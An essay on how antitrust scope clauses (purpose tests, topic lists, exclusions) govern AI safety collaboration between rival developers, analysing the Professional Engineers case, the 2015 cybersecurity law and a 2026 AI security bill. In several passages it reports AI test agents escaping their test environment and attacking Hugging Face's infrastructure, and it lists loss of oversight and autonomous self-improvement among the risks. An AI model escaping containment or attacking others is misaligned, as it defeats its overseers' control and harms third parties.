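# Defining Permissible AI Safety Collaboration by Purpose, by Topic List or by Exclusion

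## What a scope clause decides when AI rivals work together on safety

The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, compete for customers, staff and investors, but some also cooperate on safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, each ran safety evaluations on the other's public models. Both also belong, with Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which members fund safety research and exchange some information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists other ways developers could cooperate: reporting incidents to one another, pooling computing power for tests, writing technical standards, or agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold.

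Agreements between competitors are suspect under antitrust law because rivals who meet to discuss one subject can easily agree on others, such as what to charge or when to launch. Permitting joint safety work therefore requires a scope clause, the provision that defines which joint activities a statute, an agency statement or an agreement permits or protects. Drafters have three basic methods. A purpose test permits work done for a stated aim, such as reducing the risk of severe harm. A topic list permits only the research subjects or kinds of information that it names. A capability exclusion permits joint work except work that makes models more capable in general.

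### Where scope clauses appear

Congress wrote a scope clause into the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), which dates from 1984 and took its present name in 1993. The clause is the definition of "joint venture", the kind of collaboration the Act protects. It lists activities (theoretical analysis, experiments, testing of engineering techniques, production, exchange of research information) and then excludes certain commercial conduct, such as dividing a market or exchanging price information that the venture does not reasonably need. A provision that excludes conduct in this way is a conduct exclusion. A venture that fits the definition avoids the harshest antitrust rule but remains subject to antitrust law.

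The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains an antitrust exemption, meaning it states that certain conduct does not violate the antitrust laws. Companies may exchange "a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes, so the clause limits both the kind of information and the purpose of sharing it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to create a counterpart for AI.

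The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust enforcers, draw boundaries in policy statements. Lawyers now cite their 2014 statement on cybersecurity as a model for AI. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement reassured companies that share technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, but did not extend that reassurance to exchanges about price, output, customers or strategic plans. The agencies have also set boundaries by size instead of subject matter. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors contained a safe harbor, meaning conditions under which an enforcer promises lighter treatment or no challenge. It covered collaborators with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and research ventures that faced at least three other independent research efforts. The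 agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024, and Felstead doubts that the thresholds would have helped the leading AI developers.

A third place where scope matters is a notification to the government. Partners in a joint venture can notify the DOJ and the FTC of it under the NCRPA, which limits a losing defendant's liability to actual damages instead of three times that amount. The limit covers only conduct within the scope of the notification, so the partners' own description of their project acts as a scope clause that affects how much they could owe.

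The agreement between the companies comes last. Its scope clause sets what engineers may discuss with a rival's engineers, and a company that believes its partner has broken the clause can sue. The clause cannot bind a court or an enforcer, so writing "safety purposes only" at the top of a contract creates only a promise between the companies and a piece of evidence.

When a project goes outside the scope clause, the consequences depend on where the clause appears. Under an exemption, the companies lose immunity. Under a policy statement, they lose an assurance that never bound private plaintiffs. Under a notification, they again face triple damages. Under a contract, they have a dispute with their partner.

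### What Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Every contract restrains the people who sign it, so a literal reading would outlaw all contracts. Courts have therefore confined Section 1 to unreasonable restraints, which they identify by two methods.

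Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements without weighing their effects. The standard cases are price-fixing, dividing markets and restricting output. If two AI developers agreed never to sell their safest models below a certain price, a court would not consider whether the money went into safety research.

Under the rule of reason, a court weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. If the same two developers jointly designed and ran a protocol for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), a court would look at the business, the history of the arrangement and the reasons for it before deciding.

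Ancillary restraints are limits on competition that a lawful joint project needs. In the classic example, an English case of 1711, the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer for a limited time in the area where the bakery had traded. The court upheld the promise because a business is hard to sell if the seller can open up again next door. Without a sale, two bakers who promised to keep out of each other's streets would simply be dividing a market. Under the federal guidelines of 2000, the limit must be "reasonably related to the integration and reasonably necessary to achieve its procompetitive benefits". Applying that test requires knowing what the joint project is, and for AI developers the scope clause is the natural place to look.

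Section 1 requires an agreement, so a developer that slows down entirely on its own does not violate it. State attorneys general, customers and competitors can sue, as can the DOJ and the FTC, and private parties bring most antitrust cases.

### The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court applied these rules to an argument based on safety, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who worked for fees. Section 11(c) of its Code of Ethics, adopted in 1964, forbade members to "solicit or submit engineering proposals on the basis of competitive bidding". Bidding included any spoken or written estimate of cost, working days or percentage fee that would let a client compare engineers on price before choosing one. Clients were to choose an engineer on background and reputation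 and discuss money afterwards. An engineer whose client insisted on bids had to try to change the procedure and, if that failed, withdraw.

The government sued in 1972. The society admitted the essential facts and relied on an affirmative defense, which it had to prove. It argued that careful design takes more time and money than specifying a wasteful structure. Engineers who had to compete on price would therefore spend less on design, which would leave clients with buildings that cost more overall and would endanger the public.

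The trial court declined to find out whether any of this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need to. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that the rule of reason, despite its name, does not admit every reasonable argument for a restraint. Only the restraint's effect on competition matters. The safety argument hurt the society here because it worked only if the ban kept fees up. If the ban had no effect on fees, it would have left the temptation to cut corners unchanged. Proving the defense would therefore have proved the government's case. Stevens called the attempt "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

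The Court also held that the danger of badly built bridges did not justify an exception. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people when badly made, and the Court said that exceptions for dangerous goods would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". It conceded that competition might sometimes produce bad results, but Congress had chosen competition. An industry that believes it is special must ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers had done.

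The ruling is hard because a profession loses whether its safety argument is sound or bogus. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, was uneasy about that and would have left open whether the rule of reason could ever count benefits other than competition when a profession regulates itself. He still voted against the engineers because their rule was far broader than their reason for it. The rule stopped a client from consulting several engineers at once even when the client gave each of them complete information about the job.

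The majority also accepted, in a footnote, that courts have upheld marketing restraints related to a product's safety, so long as these have no anticompetitive effect and are ancillary to the seller's main purpose of protecting the public or itself. The society could also ask the trial court for permission to adopt a guideline "more closely confined to the legitimate objective of preventing deceptively low bids", but it deleted section 11(c) instead.

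NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), the society's own retrospective on the case, describes the outcome as a per se ruling. The opinion is less categorical. The Court found the restraint anticompetitive on its face, with "no elaborate industry analysis" needed, but then discussed at length why the rule of reason would not save it. The distinction matters little for AI developers, because safety could not offset lost competition on either reading. The Supreme Court relied on the ruling again in 2021, in a case about college athletes, and again said that those who wanted an exception should seek it from Congress.

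### Why the wording matters to AI developers

Many people in AI argue that competition pushes developers to cut corners, and that developers should therefore agree to compete a little less, at least on speed. The engineers in *Professional Engineers* made nearly the same argument. An antitrust expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey on safety cooperation, noticed the similarity and wrote that the case arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against competitive harm.

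David Lawrence, a former policy director of the DOJ's antitrust division, disagrees. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. His argument is cleverer than the engineers' because he points the court to a gain in competition, while they ask it to excuse a loss. But his argument depends on a forecast about catastrophes that a judge would find difficult to test, and the slowdown must be ancillary to a real joint project. Without one, the slowdown is a bare agreement between competitors, like the two bakers'.

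John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told the same outlet that the developers had put themselves in a difficult position by their choice of words. He said they could have stressed joint work on safety protocols and let slower releases follow as a by-product. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives similar advice, contrasting a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

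This advice is about changing what companies agree to do, not just how they describe it. The engineers told the Court that their ban regulated only the timing of competition, since a client could bargain over the fee after picking an engineer. The Court replied that bargaining with one seller is no substitute for competition among several. The two promises in the Holland & Knight example differ in substance, because companies that made the second would each remain free to release a model tomorrow. A scope clause helps to the extent that it changes what the parties do, or gives them the protection of a statute in which Congress has already decided that the aim is worth it.

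A pending lawsuit shows what happens when there is no scope clause. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the leading developers to slow the pace of AI, and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed class of customers. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* explains that the plaintiffs accept that any one company may slow down by itself, but object to rivals agreeing to do so. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built the case from the companies' own public statements. No agreed text defined what the companies meant to do together or ruled anything out, so the plaintiffs could supply their own definition. It is still an open question whether there was any agreement. The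 latest ruling, reported in mid-November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), only refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case.

Felstead thinks that joint red-teaming, incident reports and jointly built test models are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that most would survive the rule of reason if someone sued. But he worries that uncertainty deters companies anyway. In a shorter piece, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already public. A good scope clause would let a cautious company lawyer approve the low-risk projects. But a coordinated pause looks like a restriction of output, so the exact wording of an exemption could decide whether it is legal.

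### Three sample clauses

The three methods are easiest to compare in their plain form. These clauses are composed for illustration and come from no statute or contract.

1. **Purpose:** "work whose exclusive purpose is to reduce the risk of severe harm from frontier models".
2. **Topic list:** "jailbreak resistance, interpretability, dangerous-capability testing, model-weight security and incident reporting".
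3. **Exclusion:** "any research except work that improves the general capabilities of a party's models; no exchange of prices, product plans or release dates".

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer. Dangerous-capability testing checks whether a model could, for instance, help someone carry out a cyberattack. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. In the third clause, the part before the semicolon is a capability exclusion, and the part after it is a conduct exclusion much like the one in the NCRPA.

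Real provisions tend to mix the methods, as the 2015 cybersecurity exemption does. Considering each method separately lets the reader see which words determine what a provision permits.

The hardest projects for all three clauses involve a dual-use technique, a method that makes a model safer and also more capable or more saleable. Suppose two developers find a training method that makes models follow instructions more reliably. The model gets better at following instructions to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes fewer mistakes in a customer's bookkeeping, which customers pay for. Under the purpose clause, the word "exclusive" probably rules the method out, unless a court treats the commercial gain as a side effect. Under the topic list, the answer depends on whether the developers met to work on jailbreak resistance or on something with another name, even though the method is the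 same. Under the exclusion clause, it depends on what counts as a general capability, which AI researchers disagree about.

### Four tests for a clause

The first test is resistance to pretext, a stated safety reason that hides a commercial one. Another of the Chamber's respondents recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". A drafter can apply the test by imagining partners who want a commercial result, then asking how easily they could describe it in the clause's words and what evidence would expose them. Under the purpose clause, an investigator needs evidence of motive, from internal emails or an employee willing to talk. Under the topic list, motive is irrelevant, so partners could use "dangerous-capability testing" as an occasion to study each other's unreleased products. Motive is also irrelevant to the conduct exclusion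 in the third clause, but there this works against the partners, because exchanging release dates breaches the clause however good the reason.

Scope drift is the gradual movement of a collaboration into work that its scope clause was not meant to cover, and it can happen without bad faith. Two companies might begin by telling each other about new jailbreaks, then share the fixes, and then share the training data behind the fixes, which also improves their models at many other tasks. A clause resists drift if someone inside the project can identify the step that went out of scope. All of these steps reduce risk and concern jailbreak resistance, so a purpose clause or a topic list would give little warning. An exclusion clause would catch the training data, provided that someone measures its effect on the models.

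A scope clause ages well if it keeps its meaning as techniques change. In July 2026 some 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Joint research on containing large groups of cooperating agents now seems an obvious safety project, but the sample topic list plainly covers only reporting the incident afterwards. The purpose clause does not have this gap. How much ageing matters also depends on whether the clause is in a statute or in agency guidance. One expert in the Chamber's survey preferred guidance because Congress might set rules that technology then makes obsolete, while an agency can amend its guidance more easily.

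The remaining test is how likely a clause is to cause disputes, whether among the partners or with enforcers or private plaintiffs. That depends mostly on the kind of fact the clause relies on. Both sides can look up whether an email contained a release date, but honest people can disagree about whether a project had only one purpose or will improve a model's general abilities a year from now, and litigants certainly will. The engineers' case took six years to get from complaint to final judgment, even though the parties agreed on the essential facts.

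These tests can conflict over a single word. The word "exclusive" in the purpose clause is meant to prevent pretext, since it rules out partners with a commercial side motive. But a safer model is usually also easier to sell, so almost every useful project has some commercial motive that an opponent could use to challenge it. Changing "exclusive" to "primary" would reduce those disputes, but it would also let partners hide commercial aims behind safety work again.

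## Defining permitted work by its purpose

Besides choosing the adjective before "purpose", the drafter of a purpose test must name the harm that the work has to reduce, decide whose aims count when each partner employs thousands of people, decide who has to prove those aims, and say whether a company may later use what it learned for something else. Congress settled only some of these points in the cybersecurity statute of 2015, but a July 2026 bill that adapts the statute to AI settles most of them.

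### The cybersecurity purpose of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies that exchange threat information for a "cybersecurity purpose". The Act defines this as the purpose of protecting an information system, or the information it stores, processes or carries, "from a cybersecurity threat or security vulnerability" (LegalFix, *§ 1501. Definitions*).

The definition specifies a harm but leaves the other points open. It doesn't use words like "exclusive" or "primary", so a bank that shares a new virus's signature partly to impress its customers still has a cybersecurity purpose. Congress could be lenient about motive because the same exemption limits the kind of information companies may exchange. A virus signature is of little use for fixing prices, and few companies would lie about why they wanted one.

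A purpose test can cover new techniques and still miss a new kind of harm. The Act's definition of a cybersecurity purpose names no type of attack, so it covers malware that nobody had written in 2015. The U.S. Code (2020) and the U.S. Code (2024) print the definition in different chapters, but its substance has not changed. It protects only information systems and the information on them. Someone who copies model weights from a company's servers attacks information on an information system, so two developers who warn each other about the thief have a cybersecurity purpose. A model that helps a user design a pathogen attacks no information system, so developers who share information about that danger get little or nothing from the Act.

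The Act also has an expiry date, and Congress has already let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A stopgap funding measure then moved the date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035, but Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech.

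In the first days of December there was still no sign of a renewal past December 11. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* that on December 3 Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step toward a single bill for government funding and possibly defense policy, but the negotiators had not released its text.

### The harms in the AI bill

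The sponsors of the AI bill worry most about distillation, the training of a new model on the answers of an existing one. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary of the bill from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, reports that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Each developer sees only its own accounts, so a single company can't easily recognize a campaign that spreads its questions over several.

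Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust law had made the Forum's members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors gave the sponsors' offices input on the bill, cites his testimony.

Schiff and Senator Jim Banks, with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, introduced the bill in both chambers on July 23, 2026. The text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105), starts from a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", which is the potential for any of six outcomes:

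1. **Foreign theft or use.** China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity that one of them controls, steals, distills, weaponizes, trains, develops or deploys AI in a way that poses a significant threat to national security.
2. **Weapons.** AI substantially facilitates the development or deployment of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. **Critical infrastructure.** AI disrupts or degrades critical infrastructure, or takes it out of its operators' control, with a significant impact on security, public health or safety reasonably likely to follow.
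4. **Loss of oversight.** AI substantially reduces the ability of a developer, user, auditor or government agency to monitor, control, contain or shut it down.
5. **Self-improvement.** AI improves AI autonomously, or substantially helps to, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the outcomes above.
6. **Unauthorized access.** AI is vulnerable to intrusion, copying of its weights or mass querying that reconstructs its capabilities, where this creates a substantial risk of any outcome above or benefits one of the four countries.

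A "covered artificial intelligence security purpose" is the purpose of protecting against, identifying, evaluating, testing, analyzing, preventing, investigating or mitigating such a risk. Words like "substantially" and "significant" set a minimum severity for the outcome. For the first four outcomes, the bill sets almost no minimum likelihood, because "potential" can include a remote possibility.

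### Protected exchange and protected delay

The bill protects two kinds of joint activity. Under the first, two or more organizations outside the federal government may provide or exchange "information or assistance" relating to a covered risk, in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with that risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and personnel. A developer could therefore lend engineers to a rival or give it training data. The 2015 Act also protects assistance, but only if it relates to cybersecurity threats.

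Companies may also coordinate, or sign agreements, to delay or otherwise limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI, for the exclusive purpose of reducing covered risks. Protecting an agreement to do less testing can make sense because tests can themselves create risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, escaped during a test.

Before they begin, the companies must send written notice to the Assistant Attorney General in charge of the DOJ's antitrust division, naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so notice given earlier the same day appears to be enough. The bill also doesn't limit how long the restriction can last. The DOJ may use the notice only to seek an injunction and must keep it from the public, so customers waiting for a delayed model would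 not learn from the DOJ that its maker had agreed with a rival to hold it back.

Just Security gives two reasons for protecting agreements to delay a release. The first is to prevent distillation. Anthropic initially offered a preview of Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyberattack skills, only to a group of trusted partners, which also kept it away from Chinese laboratories that might copy it. A limited release can't do this if another American company sells a comparable model to the public in the same month. The second is to allow time for government testing. An executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before the release of new frontier models. Several companies might be willing to give the government longer if their rivals did the same, but none wants to lose those weeks alone. In both cases the companies would be agreeing to hold back a product, and a court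 might condemn that under the per se rule.

### How pure the purpose must be

A purpose test can require that safety be a genuine reason for the work, the primary reason or the only one. The choice matters for the exchange of account records that the sponsors have in mind, because blocking distillation protects revenue as well as national security. A copied model that anyone can download competes with the original.

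If the security reason only has to be genuine, the exchange would qualify, but so would many cartels, because most companies can find one real safety reason for something they want to do anyway. The 2015 definition is close to this standard. If security has to be the primary reason, a judge must rank the companies' motives, and internal documents will support more than one ranking. If it has to be the only reason, which is the ordinary meaning of "exclusive", the exchange would not qualify, and the bill would not protect the project it was written for.

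The sponsors deal with this by defining an action's purpose as exclusive if "not more than an insubstantial part of the relevant action" is for other purposes. This definition works well when an action has separate parts. Suppose two developers exchange a file of suspicious accounts that lists each account's network addresses, patterns of use and monthly spending. The addresses and patterns of use serve the security purpose, but the spending column does not, and a judge can see that without having to determine the developers' motives.

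The definition works less well for a single act with two motives. If a company sends a rival a list of account names to protect both the country and its own sales, the act has no separate commercial part for a judge to remove. A judge who looks for separate parts that serve other purposes would find none and protect the exchange, but one who weighs motives might find the commercial motive substantial and refuse.

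Tax law has a close precedent. An American charity must operate "exclusively" for exempt purposes, though federal regulations let it devote an insubstantial part of its activities to other purposes. In 1945 the Supreme Court applied a similarly worded exemption to a Better Business Bureau that educated the public about fraud but also promoted a profitable business community. The bureau lost its exemption because one substantial purpose was not exempt, despite its good ones. A court that read the AI bill the same way would be hard on companies whose security work also protects their sales.

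### Whose purpose, and who proves it

The exemption is an affirmative defense. A company that relies on it must prove, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that its own actions were in good faith and exclusively for the permitted purpose. Each company must prove this separately, so one partner could lose its protection while the other keeps it for the same project.

The bill does not specify whose purpose counts inside a company. Just Security wants a legal rule clear enough that company lawyers can let technical researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly. The researchers' motives will often be legitimate, but a plaintiff trying to defeat the defense will look for messages from the sales and strategy departments. If a single executive wrote that the joint project would also slow down a smaller rival, the whole project could lose the defense.

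Placing the burden of proof on the companies makes the clause more resistant to pretext, because a record that doesn't show why they exchanged something counts against them. But it also rewards good paperwork, which partners with a commercial aim can produce too. And since a defense applies only after someone sues, a company must pay to litigate its own motives. A cautious lawyer would consider that expense before approving any contact between the companies.

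The bill would still change the law by requiring judges to consider safety justifications that concern one of the six risks. In *Professional Engineers* the Supreme Court refused to consider whether safety justified the restraint. Under the bill, a company that proved its safety purpose would win.

### What happens to the information afterwards

A company that receives information for a good reason may later find a profitable use for it. The bill therefore contains a use limitation, a rule that information received for one purpose may not be used for another. A recipient keeps its protection only if it uses the information or assistance for a covered security purpose and has "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. For example, a company might keep a rival's account records within its security team, log who opens them, and delete them after a set period.

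The bill requires the recipient to use the information for a security purpose, but not exclusively, and the controls need only "limit the extent" of other uses. This limitation applies to the recipient, and a company that sends information in good faith keeps its protection whatever the recipient does.

### Price-fixing, boycotts and injunctions

The bill also states that its protection for exchange does not permit price-fixing, dividing a market, monopolizing, boycotting, or exchanging price or cost information. This exclusion names only the exchange provision, so no similar limit applies to the protection for coordinated delay.

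The sponsors may have had a practical reason for this. A coordinated delay already restricts output, so a general ban on cartel conduct might have cancelled the protection. Price-fixing would still be illegal, since setting a price does not delay or limit a release. Market division is harder to rule out. If one developer agrees to hold back its biology model for a year while another holds back its coding agent, each has limited a release, and together they have divided a market. The bill's only obstacles to such a deal are the requirement of an exclusive purpose, the notice and the possibility of an injunction.

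The ban on boycotts could also get in the way of the sponsors' main project. Developers who exchange lists of suspicious accounts may want to agree not to serve the people behind those accounts. Such an agreement is arguably a boycott, which the exchange provision does not protect. The developers might do better to describe it as an agreement to limit the "use" of AI, send the DOJ a notice and rely on the delay provision.

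Sen. Adam Schiff's office presents these rules as stricter than they are. In its summary, the office lists boycotts and market allocation as things that "stay illegal", without distinguishing exchanging information from coordinating delays, and says companies must notify the DOJ before "any coordinated action". The bill, which is what a court would apply, requires notice only for coordinated delays and limits. The exclusion also does not cover release dates or product plans, so partners with a security reason could exchange both.

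The Attorney General can ask a court to stop conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption does not block the injunction if the companies fail to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or if they prove both but the Attorney General shows that their conduct is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. Harm to competition alone does not lift the exemption. A delay that meets the good faith and purpose tests could therefore harm customers a great deal and still be lawful, provided that it did not increase those risks.

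This second ground could be important in a dispute over a slowdown. The covered risks include China's development of threatening AI, so the government could argue that a pause by American companies increases risk by letting Chinese laboratories catch up. A judge would have to choose between the government's forecast and the companies'. An injunction on this ground would end the pause, but the companies would owe no damages for the months before the injunction.

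### From the June draft to the July bill

Five weeks before the bill appeared, Latta had drafted an earlier version as an amendment to other legislation. That version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), is dated June 18. The two have the same structure, but several provisions changed.

| Provision | U.S. House draft, June 18 | U.S. Senate bill, July 23 |
|---|---|---|
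| Foreign theft or use | Fifth on the list, without "distilled" | First on the list, with "distilled" |
| Critical infrastructure | Includes impact on "national economic security" | Economic security removed |
| Self-improvement | "Reasonable risk" of another listed harm | "Substantial risk" of another listed harm |
| "Insubstantial part" | Of the use of the information or assistance | Of the action |
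| What the delay provision protects | Exchanging information or assistance in order to coordinate a delay | Coordinating or agreeing on the delay |
| Notice of a delay | Attorney General and FTC | Assistant Attorney General only |
| What removes protection, apart from failure of proof | Attorney General or FTC determines that the companies act in bad faith or are unreasonably anticompetitive | For injunctions only, the Attorney General shows that the conduct is likely to increase risk |

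The change to "insubstantial part" moves the risk of scope drift away from the sender. Under the June wording, exclusivity depended on what happened to the information after the exchange. If a developer sent a rival dangerous prompts in good faith and the rival's engineers added them to general training data six months later, the sender could have lost its protection because of something it did not do and could not see. Under the July wording, a court looks at the sender's own action. That is fairer to the sender, but a collaboration that begins within the permitted purpose and gradually contributes to the partners' products no longer fails the definition. Only the recipient's loosely worded use limitation would apply to it.

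The June wording was also a poor fit for delays, because holding back a model is not a "use" of information. It protected companies while they discussed a delay but did not clearly protect the delay they agreed on. The July bill covers both the discussion and the delay.

The sponsors also changed who can take protection away. In June, a determination by the Attorney General or the FTC was enough, so the exemption would have depended on the goodwill of whoever ran those agencies. In July, the sponsors left the decision to a court. The FTC would no longer receive notices, and it lost its express power to seek an injunction. It could still bring a case under the existing antitrust laws, but it would have to discover the delay by other means, and the companies could raise the exemption as a defense.

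### How a list of harms ages

The July bill uses a purpose test that depends on a list of harms. "Safety" alone is too vague to prove in court, so drafters have to name harms, even though they often present a purpose test as the alternative to naming things. Those harms can go out of date just as research topics can.

New technology prompted very little of the redrafting between June and July. The June draft already mentioned distillation under unauthorized access, which covered mass querying "designed to distill" a model for the benefit of one of the four countries. Adding "distilled" to the item on foreign theft made clear that it covered distillation and put the sponsors' main concern at the top. The list also became narrower when economic security was dropped, perhaps because almost any commercial setback can be called a threat to the economy.

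The attack on Hugging Face, which took place between the two drafts, was a better test of how the definition ages. The June text already covered it, without anyone having to foresee hundreds of agents cooperating on an attack, because an agent that breaks out of a test environment reduces its developer's ability to "contain" it. The sponsors did not have to change the words that describe outcomes, such as losing control or building a weapon, but they added "distilled", which describes a method.

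Five weeks is a short trial, and a list of outcomes can still be incomplete. The bill does not name large-scale fraud, election manipulation or chatbots that encourage users to harm themselves. Companies that wanted to cooperate on these problems would have to show that the work fell under one of the six items, or wait for Congress to amend the list. Congress's trouble with a routine extension of the 2015 Act suggests that they might wait for years.

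The bill also takes its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from that Act by reference. If the Act lapsed again, a court would probably still apply those definitions, but writing them into the bill would remove the doubt.

### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the Judiciary Committee in each chamber on the day it was introduced. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* lists no later stage for the Senate version. The House version, H.R. 9914, has nine sponsors from both parties. FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* showed no further action on it in late August.

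The annual defense authorization act offers another route. Gold reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in it earlier in the year. Whether the final act contains one is unknown. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026) reported that negotiators were still finishing the bill in early December, and that lawmakers expected it might pass together with the next funding measure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes chip exports to China as the main technology dispute in the November talks.

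If neither route succeeds before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, the bill dies and its sponsors must introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help Schiff and Whitesides. Whitesides also co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety that plans to help write and advance AI legislation.

The companies have meanwhile made the subject more controversial by seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about it and that the Trump administration objected. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse". According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether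 a waiver for joint safety work would strengthen the largest developers. These critics are attacking the companies' request, but the bill's delay provision would give the companies much of what they want if they can prove their purpose.

### The case for a purpose test

The best argument for a purpose test is that it covers techniques that do not exist yet. None of the verbs in the bill's definition limits companies to a particular method. If researchers invent a new way to monitor groups of cooperating agents, say in 2028, two developers can start working on it together immediately.

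A researcher who finds a flaw in one company's model may suspect that other companies' models have it too and want to warn them before an attacker notices. Just Security points out that the existing legal tools are too slow for this. FTC advisory opinions and DOJ business reviews, in which the agencies tell companies how they view a proposed project, often take months. Notification under the NCRPA suits ventures with formal contracts, which urgent exchanges between engineers seldom have.

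The article also argues that a statute, unlike agency guidance, can bind private plaintiffs and cover claims under state law, and that it would help companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, such as SpaceXAI and the startups. Both are good arguments for legislating, but they would support a statute with a topic list just as well.

### Mixed motives and "mitigating" loss of oversight

The main weakness of a purpose test is that competitors rarely have only one purpose. The drafters reply that the safeguards work together. Just Security argues that the burden of proof, internal controls, notice and injunctions make it "highly unlikely" that companies could abuse the exemption, and that anything beyond good-faith work on covered risks stays subject to every existing remedy.

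That reply is persuasive for information that a company can keep in one place. A list of fraudulent accounts is useful to a security team and nearly useless to the people who build the next model, so controls can keep it within the security team. The paper also relies on the record of the 2015 Act, which it credits with making the law much clearer, even if the Act changed little about what was legal. But that Act combined its purpose test with a limit on the type of information, and the assistance it protects must relate to cybersecurity threats. Its record is weak evidence for a bill under which companies could help each other train their models.

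The bill's fourth risk is the potential for AI to reduce a developer's or user's ability to control it, and "mitigating" that risk is a protected purpose. Much ordinary model training fits this description. Methods that train a model to follow instructions, stop when told and report what it has done make it easier to control, but many of them are dual-use. Two developers could exchange training data, methods and even the engineers who run the training, and truthfully describe all of it as mitigating loss of oversight.

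The drafters would answer that such work is not exclusively for security. They may be right, but the other safeguards give them little help here. A recipient that trains its model with the shared method satisfies the use limitation, because it has used the method for a covered purpose. No internal control can keep the benefit from paying customers, because the improvement is in the model they use. The notice requirement does not apply, since nobody has delayed anything. The outcome therefore depends on how a judge reads "exclusive purpose". If the judge counts the parts of the action, every part concerned control, and the bill protects an exchange that could improve both companies' products. If the judge weighs motives, the commercial gain is substantial, and the defense fails even for researchers who never thought about sales.

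A company lawyer approving the exchange cannot know which reading a court will adopt. One of the Chamber of Commerce's respondents wrote that Congress was unlikely to produce a coherent result with a "one-size statutory exemption", and this provision lends some support to that concern. The sponsors could narrow the provision by protecting a training method only if it does little for a model beyond making it safer. But that condition depends on how the method affects the model, regardless of why the companies exchanged it.

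## Defining permitted work by a list of research topics

A company lawyer who cannot predict how a judge will weigh motives has good reason to prefer a topic list, because the lawyer only has to check whether the proposed work is on it. How reliable that check is depends on what the list names. Some lists name activities, such as testing or exchanging data, whatever the subject. Others name kinds of information, such as the network address an attack came from. Most AI researchers would probably first write a list of research subjects, such as jailbreak resistance, and these lists go out of date fastest.

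### Activities in the research venture statute

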